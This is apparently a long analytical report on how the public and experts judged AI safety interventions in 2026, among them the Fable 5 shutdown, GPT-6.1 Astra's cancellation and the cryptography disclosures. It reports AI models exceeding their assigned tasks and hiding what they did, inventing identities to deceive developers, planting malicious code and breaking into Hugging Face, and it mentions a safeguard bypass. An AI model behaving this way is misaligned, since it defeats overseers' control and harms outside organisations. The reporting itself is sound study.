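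In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz collected the first reactions of the people who worry most about losing control of AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, said the order disproved the idea that governments would never hinder AI, and that a ban on superintelligence could arrive just as suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, said he could not yet tell whether the order was good or bad, and asked people to stop claiming that he must be celebrating. Liron Shapira, another campaigner, welcomed the precedent but called officials' handling of the order spiteful and stupid.

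None of these three treated the order as evidence about Fable 5. They already believed advanced AI was dangerous, and they learned from the order that a government might act on such a belief. A shutdown can therefore change what people think is politically possible without changing how dangerous they think AI is, and a poll about danger alone would not detect that change.

### Revenge or a mistake

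Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, thought the order looked like payback for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth had made this interpretation more plausible by boasting on June 13 that every passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Brown also asked why a model too dangerous for British or Canadian users would be safe for American users.

That question is fair, but it doesn't prove a hidden motive. Export controls apply to foreigners, and officials in a hurry may have used the quickest legal tool they had. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration and become a critic of it, said he could not tell whether he was looking at an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security.

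Many security professionals concluded instead that officials had misunderstood the evidence. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the response was far out of proportion and that the researchers had asked the model ordinary defensive questions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter whose signatories saw no real risk that justified the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* later reported more than 80.

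The two-actor model leaves out this third possibility, an official who means well but is easily frightened. Such an official intervenes almost as often when there is no hazard as when there is one, so his intervention, like a self-interested actor's, is weak evidence of danger. But the damage to trust is different. People who think he made an honest mistake may still believe his stated reasons and be satisfied if he takes better technical advice next time, while those who think he wanted revenge will want someone to limit his powers.

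Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that its legal basis was very shaky because Congress never designed the relevant powers for AI systems that people use over the internet. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government at least had a plausible legal framework, unlike in the Pentagon dispute.

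Politicians abroad talked mainly about dependence on the United States. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticized his own country for putting safety regulation ahead of building AI. He was using an American safety intervention as an argument against British safety policy, a form of backlash that a survey of Americans would not detect.

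### A company undone by its own warnings

Other commentators blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it. Sacks argued that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a flaw in Mythos's safeguards.

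Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering eight months earlier, was now relying on its warnings, while Anthropic, after years of telling people to take AI risk seriously, was now telling them that this risk was small. To explain this consistently, Anthropic could say that a model's general power is different from the severity of a single flaw, and Sacks could say that a company should live up to its own standards. But anyone who already thought that warnings about AI were a tactic could see both sides invoking or dismissing them as it suited them.

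Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, understood why people felt that Anthropic had brought the action on itself, but he called it outrageous and urged people to judge it on its merits. Mowshowitz had less patience with the idea that the company deserved its treatment, writing that someone who complains that the house is cold still has the right to object when somebody burns it down.

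Some people suspected the wrong party's motives. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware story guessed that Anthropic had wanted the shutdown because the model cost too much to run and the publicity was good. One anonymous comment can't establish what the public believes, but it does show that people can suspect the company of staging a safety scare even when the government ordered the shutdown over the company's objections.

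The episode also gave AI companies a reason to say less about the dangers of AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage them from being open with the government about their models. If they become more guarded, the public will hear fewer warnings from the people best placed to give them.

### What the leaked reasons changed

Once people knew the dispute concerned a particular flaw, they could argue about how serious it was. Outsiders could try the same tasks on other models, and the open letter's signatories relied on such comparisons when they said the capability was widely available. The explanation made the order look weaker to them. In the worked example, giving reasons increased belief in the hazard because it showed that the actor was careful. Here, the reasons gave experts something to check, and most of those who commented were unconvinced.

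Brown still made the charge of revenge on June 15, although she knew about the Amazon report and Sacks's denial. A reason given after the action, by an adviser on social media, does little to reassure someone who already thinks the actor has a grudge. In the wary observer's case, too, an explanation restored only part of the missing trust.

Expert opinion did not settle the matter within the administration either. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat." When evidence is kept secret, showing it to an outside expert is a sensible remedy only if both sides accept that expert.

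The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, might have played this role. But according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) was still asking the department, in a letter, for the factual basis of its finding and an account of its technical evaluation.

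The risk of helping attackers justified withholding only the details of how the bypass worked. Anthropic described the problem in general terms within hours. Officials could have said that same evening that they knew of a flaw, thought it gave attackers serious help, and would lift the order once the company fixed it. Sacks made roughly these points a day later.

Asked on June 19 whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, President Trump told Axios (2026), "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He praised the company for responding quickly and responsibly, and said he had come away from a summit that week thinking Amodei was nice and smart. People inclined to see the affair as a security problem could take this as a sign that the company had cooperated, while those inclined to see it as politics would notice how quickly the threat had disappeared after a friendly meeting, even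 though the flaw had not yet been publicly resolved.

### How the models came back

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that Lutnick and Bessent had helped calm the dispute, and that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe enough to return. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users around the world regained access on July 1, nearly three weeks after losing it.

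Anthropic published its own account of the evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. It had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also increased refusals of harmless requests.

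Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly share information about serious bypasses, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the lifting of the controls to such commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

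After this ending, the administration could say that it had found a vulnerability and made the company fix it, while Anthropic could say that the vulnerability had not given access to anything dangerous. If no one ever uses the technique for an attack, that will fit both accounts, which is another instance of the prevention paradox. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, that helps the company's case more than the government's, but the public had only Anthropic's account of what the government's testers found.

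Lutnick offered no technical explanation when he confirmed the decision. According to Bove, he wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI system does what its designers intend, but readers could just as easily have thought he meant that the company had complied with the government. In a July 1 headline, the technology site Wccftech still said the department had "never explained" the controls (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

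One proposal from the settlement could make the next shutdown easier to explain. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. The scale would measure how much the technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A government could publish the score without revealing the technique. The score would be more like a forecaster's probability than a bare instruction to take shelter, provided that someone other than the company and the government could check it.

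### Two stories and no comparison

Neither episode has a comparison group. The closest case came two weeks after the shutdown, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request (Fortune, 2026). But that restriction came before launch, OpenAI had no public feud with the government, and few people lost anything they had been using. Any of these factors could explain a difference in the reaction.

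Nearly all the people quoted in both cases were executives, investors, politicians, researchers or professional commentators. They had followed the companies for years, and many had a stake in the result. OpenAI employees had shares to sell, and security experts wanted a tool back. Most of the public had no stake and may have heard only that a company had fired its boss, or that the government had switched off an AI. People with so little information may well have been more inclined than the experts to infer danger, as the experiments on unnoticed silence would suggest.

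Other factors also influenced public opinion in both periods. In June 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Trump had signed an executive order on testing new models ten days before the shutdown. Users were angry with the company that same week because some of Fable 5's answers had been secretly weakened. Ball joked that Anthropic had thrown away its goodwill and that an administration that hated the company had immediately restored it. If so, some of the sympathy for Anthropic came from users losing the model or from dislike of the administration, and would have appeared even if the shutdown order had come with a full report.

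Most of the experts quoted about Fable 5 were unconvinced that the danger was real, so a drastic step taken "for safety" does not automatically convince informed people. Denying that safety was the reason does not always keep it out of the story either, since OpenAI's executives tried that and failed. Surveys would be needed to show how often either thing happens and whether the wider public reacts as these commentators did.

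## AI models that companies withheld, restricted or cancelled

Anthropic could answer the government's case against Fable 5 because it had the model and could run its own tests. When a company withholds its own model, outsiders can't run their own tests to challenge the decision, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and on reports from anyone it allows to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several such decisions since 2019, and the amount of explanation and checking has varied widely.

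### GPT-2, the first "too dangerous" model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs of English. The company said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse, or to impersonate others. It published a research paper, some sample texts and a version about a twelfth of the size. Outsiders could see roughly how the model worked, but they couldn't test the full version.

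Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. Many researchers were annoyed anyway. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing it.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. That August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, and withholding the original then achieved very little. OpenAI released the full-sized model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

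Critics still cite GPT-2 as the AI industry's original false alarm. They are right about the model itself, since anyone has been able to download it since 2019 and no disaster followed. But fraudsters and propagandists now use its far more capable successors in the ways OpenAI described. People who remember only the headlines will know that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but not that it correctly predicted how later models would be misused.

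### Mythos Preview and the model that followed it

Anthropic published far more about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. Its system card said that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the card was 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model it was not selling. Anthropic said the model was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a group of companies, including Amazon's cloud business, so that they could fix their code before attackers had a similar model.

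The company's 244 pages are its own account, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, provided an outside check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag." Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

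The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the public had access to a model that could get halfway through the attack.

AISI also said its results don't show whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The technology reporter Tom Quinn concluded from this that the threat Anthropic described had not yet been confirmed or ruled out. The argument continued, but AISI's results shifted its focus from Anthropic's motives to the strength of real companies' defenses, which other people can investigate.

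On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had said no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version. Fable 5 automatically sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

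Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, so the release was consistent with that condition. A cynic could still say that the company had spent the spring advertising an expensive product. The condition was weak because Anthropic itself decided when it had been met. It relied on its own evaluations and on outside testers who tried to break the safeguards, and within days of the release Amazon's researchers had found the bypass that led to the government's order.

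Anthropic still restricts the versions with fewer safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's product page for a later model, repeats that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks.

### A restriction on page after page

Fable 5's hidden restriction on advanced AI development passed some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a 319-page system card, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

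AI researchers found the passage almost immediately and objected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that purpose and let everyone else use it. His proposal helps test a company's motive, because one would expect a company trying to stay ahead to restrain only its competitors.

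The day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible by showing users when a request went to the weaker model and giving software developers a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologized and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff."

Anthropic kept the restriction itself and gave two reasons for it. Its terms of service forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up with the United States, for example by using Fable 5 to get more out of their own chips. The first is an ordinary commercial reason, and giving both made it hard to tell how much of the restriction was about safety. Still, admitting the commercial reason was more honest than leaving it out.

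In the criticism that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, the researchers complained about fairness and concealment after finding out that their tool had been giving them worse answers. None of it suggests that learning of the restriction made people more afraid of AI. The quick reversal probably limited the damage, but the government shut the model down two days later, so nobody can tell how long the resentment would have lasted.

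### Retiring GPT-4o without mentioning safety

In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were deeply attached to the model's warm manner. When OpenAI first tried to remove it in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o for good because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and newer models had improved. Outsiders couldn't check the percentage, and in a service with hundreds of millions of users it could still mean several hundred thousand people.

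OpenAI did not present GPT-4o's retirement as a safety measure. But in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering, and by the time of the retirement several families had sued, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility in the first of those cases. It was natural to suspect that safety, or at least legal liability, had played a part in the retirement.

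A company in this position has good reason to avoid the word "safety," because the families' lawyers could quote it in court. Its silence about safety is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it believed the model was. The case also shows why counts of announced safety interventions are incomplete, since some withdrawals made partly for safety will have been recorded as routine product changes.

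Users who petitioned to keep GPT-4o described losing a companion, which fits the research on reactance. It is unclear whether an announcement that the model had harmed people would have persuaded them to give it up or made them angrier. Nobody appears to have asked them, before and after the retirement, how dangerous they thought GPT-4o was.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and two missing scores

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview. According to the summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model took actions beyond its assigned task without asking and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

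These reasons are specific and concern loss of control more directly than anything Anthropic said about Mythos, but they came with much less evidence. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, but the announcement did not make clear how much worse. An increase from 1 to 2 percent of tasks in which a model hides its mistakes would be much less serious than an increase to 40 percent.

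British scientists welcomed the decision and asked for more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying in scope, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He thought the risk to the public was real, but said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

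All the scientists quoted there accepted that OpenAI had found a real problem, although they had seen no data. One reason may be that other evidence already suggested a problem. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the day before the scientists commented, AISI had published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, in simulations, this model invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects, and that it attempted unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

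Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company was making it. He noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and that a competitor under the same pressure might release a flawed model. He added that OpenAI had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and work on the failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The release shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the new version. Outsiders could judge the improvement if they had the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations. Publishing those scores would not help anyone attack a computer, so an information hazard is a poor excuse for withholding them.

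### Two cryptography findings in one week

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, at the end of a week in which Anthropic's encryption research reached the public in two very different ways.

On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published its research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, it had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body that lists 21 members, most of them at universities. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the research, explained that the attack in Anthropic's research would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks on those standards, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The group expected others to improve the attack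 but recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

Anyone with the training could read Anthropic's mathematics and disagree with the group. The second set of findings was secret. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that these weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, but they withheld the algorithms, the methods and exactly when they had made the discoveries.

The US government told the public on Wednesday that AI companies had found something. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, reports that people online had little information and made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks.

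Experts guessed too, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their public comments. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken," though he added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

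If Valsorda was right, the secrecy hid the affected algorithms from ordinary users better than from skilled attackers, who could study the same guidance. Nobody had confirmed his inference by the time the companies made their statement. Whether or not he was right, advice to replace an unnamed weak system can reveal which system it is.

People also inferred danger from the arrangements for an orderly disclosure. CIRG's website had appeared shortly before Monday's assessment, with a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise of a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a group formed to give measured advice fed the speculation just by existing. She blames AI hype and urges everyone to wait for the facts. That was good advice about Monday's research, which was harmless, but a reader who therefore ignored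 all the rumors would have missed the second discovery, which a foreign government confirmed on the day her article appeared.

### What outside confirmation can replace

That confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms. He also said there was no immediate threat and that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

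This kind of confirmation can partly replace a public explanation, because an outsider who has seen the evidence can report whether it is sound without revealing the dangerous details.

The two-actor model gives a rough estimate of how much outside confirmation can raise belief in a hazard. After an unexplained intervention, the trusting observer put the chance of a real hazard at 0.29 and the chance that the actor was careful at 0.19. Suppose an outside body then confirms the danger. If the observer thinks the body would do so with probability 0.9 if the hazard were real and 0.1 if it were not, the odds of a real hazard rise ninefold and its probability rises to 0.79. That is higher than the 0.59 the observer reached when the actor explained the intervention but nobody checked the explanation.

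Trust in the actor recovers only to 0.37, well below its initial 0.60. The observer now thinks the hazard is probably real, but a self-interested actor could also have come across a real hazard.

Much depends on whether the outside body looked for itself. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that it merely repeats what it has been told, the probabilities of confirmation become 0.95 with a hazard and 0.55 without one. Hazard belief then rises only from 0.29 to 0.41. (All these figures are invented, like those in the original example.)

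By this standard, the checks on Mythos Preview and the lattice research were strong. AISI ran its own tests and published the scores, and CIRG's specialists signed an assessment of public mathematics. The NCSC's confirmation is harder to rate. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians tested the finding or accepted the briefing. He referred to the NSA any questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret.

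The NCSC had less to gain than the companies. It did not bring forward its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, although Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the NCSC's deadlines were not optional. The NCSC's statement should make a reasonable person considerably more confident that the weaknesses exist. It is much weaker evidence that they pose no immediate threat, because that depends on details nobody has released, and a government trying to prevent a panic would say so whether or not it was true.

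The public also has to trust whoever confirms a claim. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, yet the agency had been the most useful source of technical information. He also understands that outside experts who knew the details had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access if they spoke. Such experts can't correct a misleading official statement, so their silence doesn't show that they agree with it.

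Even when the confirmation of a hazard is perfectly credible, people need some of the reasons behind it to respond well. A hospital that knows an encryption weakness is real can't tell which of its systems to fix first unless somebody names the algorithm. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will replace their encryption in a hurry and take important services down as a result.

GPT-6.1 Astra had no comparable public confirmation. AISI's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra made OpenAI's account more plausible, but they concerned a different model. OpenAI could have answered most of the scientists' questions with little effort by letting AISI repeat the two evaluations and publish one sentence on each.

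### Marketing, distraction and regulatory capture

Skeptics have offered three main explanations for why AI companies call their own products dangerous. The first is marketing, because a model that can threaten the world's software also sounds useful for office work. The second is distraction, because talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. The third is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors.

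The charges of marketing and distraction tend to come from different people. Anandkumar's complaint about GPT-2 was partly about marketing. The distraction charge comes mainly from researchers who study present harms. When thousands of people signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined futures and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

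Some people in the AI industry, as well as in government, make the regulatory-capture charge. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI under the control of a few companies. LeCun had an interest in the matter, because Meta gave away its models and stood to lose from such rules. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team, said that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. David Sacks accused Anthropic of much the same thing in 2025.

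Some people who take the danger seriously share this worry. Barez, who thinks flaws like those in GPT-6.1 Astra can pose serious risks, warned that companies might capture the evaluation of AI systems for their own benefit.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all three stories are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also lists people who gave up money to speak out. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, at the risk of losing $2 million in shares.

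Some of his examples are less independent than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton, whom he describes as unaffiliated with a major AI company, worked at Google for a decade and left in 2023 to warn about AI. Academics may also have reasons to believe their field is very important. Even so, the survey and the resignations are very hard to explain if the companies invented the danger to sell products.

Alexander's second argument is that some company leaders held these views long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about how to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. These statements are good evidence that his concern about AI risk is sincere.

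It is weaker evidence about any particular announcement, because companies contain people with different aims. Alexander himself recounts a story from The New Yorker about Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to work on policy at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money. One person at such a company could raise a warning out of sincere fear, and a colleague could publicize it because they thought it would impress investors.

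Sincere concern about risk can also coexist with regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that regulations often win support from an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups favored bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted the legal shops closed. A single AI company can have both moral and commercial motives for a decision, and its leaders may not know which one led them to it.

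Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Those headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The simple version of the charge therefore looks wrong for the public, though such warnings could still distract legislators and journalists, who have limited time.

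### Warnings that hurt the company

Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be incredibly stupid, and events in 2026 offer some support for it. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos gave Sacks an argument for the order that shut it down. Jackson cites signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and says OpenAI must have noticed.

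On this view, a company damages its reputation by warning people about its product. Officials treat it as a weapons maker, customers look elsewhere, and the public wonders why it keeps building something it fears. If so, the warnings are poor marketing, and anyone who also believes companies issue them as marketing has to say that the companies misjudged their own interests.

Anthropic's warnings may have been insincere even though the government later turned them against the company, because Anthropic could not have known in April 2026 that this would happen. The warnings also did not obviously hurt its finances, and a model considered too dangerous to sell can still attract investors to the company that made it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

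OpenAI's later warning is somewhat more credible because the company could foresee that describing its own model as deceptive might bring trouble. By September, everyone in the industry had seen what happened to Fable 5. OpenAI also cancelled the launch shortly before its annual developer conference, where it might have announced the model.

The charges fit some decisions better than others. Marketing is a plausible partial motive for the Mythos announcement, in which Anthropic told customers that it had the most powerful model in the world. It fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because businesses have no use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and lies about it. Regulatory capture is about laws, but the related motive of hampering competitors fits the hidden restriction on AI development better than any of the others. Critics who allege distraction could point to GPT-4o, where the company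 talked about usage figures while families had sued over deaths.

Alexander is right that the risk claims did not originate as a corporate plot. But showing that Amodei was worried in 2013 doesn't answer people who doubt a specific announcement. The company can answer them by publishing evidence or letting somebody else check the claim.

### Which warnings came true

A charge of crying wolf needs a warning and an outcome to compare it with. The company decisions offer few clean comparisons.

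| Company's warning | What happened next | Was it a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 for mass deception (2019) | Full release after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse | Yes for GPT-2, though similar misuse came with later models |
| Mythos Preview is too good at attacking software (April 2026) | AISI confirmed much of its skill, and a guarded version went on sale in June | No as to its ability; nobody can say what an open release would have done |
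| Fable 5 could help adversaries build AI (June 2026) | The restriction became visible and stayed | Impossible to judge |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions and hides it (September 2026) | OpenAI cancelled it and released a successor | Impossible to judge, though related models have behaved this way |
| AI has found weaknesses in current cryptography (December 2026) | Britain confirmed the discovery | No as to the weaknesses; too early to judge the threat |

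This section omits the retirement of GPT-4o because OpenAI did not present it as a warning. OpenAI withdrew the model after the alleged harm and gave a reason other than that harm.

The release of Fable 5 is the case most likely to mislead people. Fable 5 came with safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, but someone who heard in April that a model was too dangerous for the public, and in June that the public could buy it, might reasonably conclude that the April warning was false. A summer without serious harm would not settle whether the warning was right, because the safeguards could have prevented the harm (the prevention paradox).

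Real harm had also occurred before the GPT-6.1 Astra warning. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Jackson reports that they had also accessed Australian government medical data, which OpenAI apparently did not tell officials about for weeks. Although these incidents don't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done the same, they show that AI agents exceeding their instructions were already a practical problem. People therefore had to assume much less to believe this warning than to believe OpenAI's claims in 2019.

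People who treat these cases as one group will find support for what they already believe about AI risk. Skeptics can point to GPT-2 and the release of Fable 5, while people who are worried can point to AISI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies do not always announce decisions to withhold a model. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

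A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when it comes from employees talking to a reporter than from a company's press office. Employees can still exaggerate, and many own shares whose value depends on the models seeming powerful. The news report described the employees' fears but gave no test results that others could examine, so it is closer to a reason without evidence than to a full explanation.

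OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The record supports Anthropic's point about internal models, as Jackson blames many of the incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations on the company's repeated failure to secure its models internally.

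Withholding a model from customers is therefore only a partial precaution. If a model used internally harms someone outside the company, and the company reports it, the incident can provide the evidence of danger that is missing when precautions succeed (the prevention paradox). If the company never disclosed that it was withholding a dangerous model, the public will learn of the danger and the concealment at the same time.

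## Polls on AI risk before and after these episodes

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough since 2025 to show roughly when opinion changed. Worry about AI rose sharply in the year before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. It barely changed on the questions that pollsters repeated after the government shut down Fable 5 in June.

### A rise that came too early

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38 percent expected more good. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,562 adults by telephone in April 2025, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. It asked 1,397 adults the same question in March 2026, with a margin of 3.3 points. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 percent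 now expected more harm and 34 percent more good. The 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

Much of the rise probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time. The share who gave no answer fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4.

Quinnipiac asked again in September, after the government had shut down and restored Fable 5 and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Yet the share expecting more harm was 53 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30.

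Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also records a rise over the year in the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good, from 31 to 39 percent. But the share had been 40 percent in 2023, so the rise reversed two years of improvement in opinion. Gallup's numbers are lower than Quinnipiac's, probably because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

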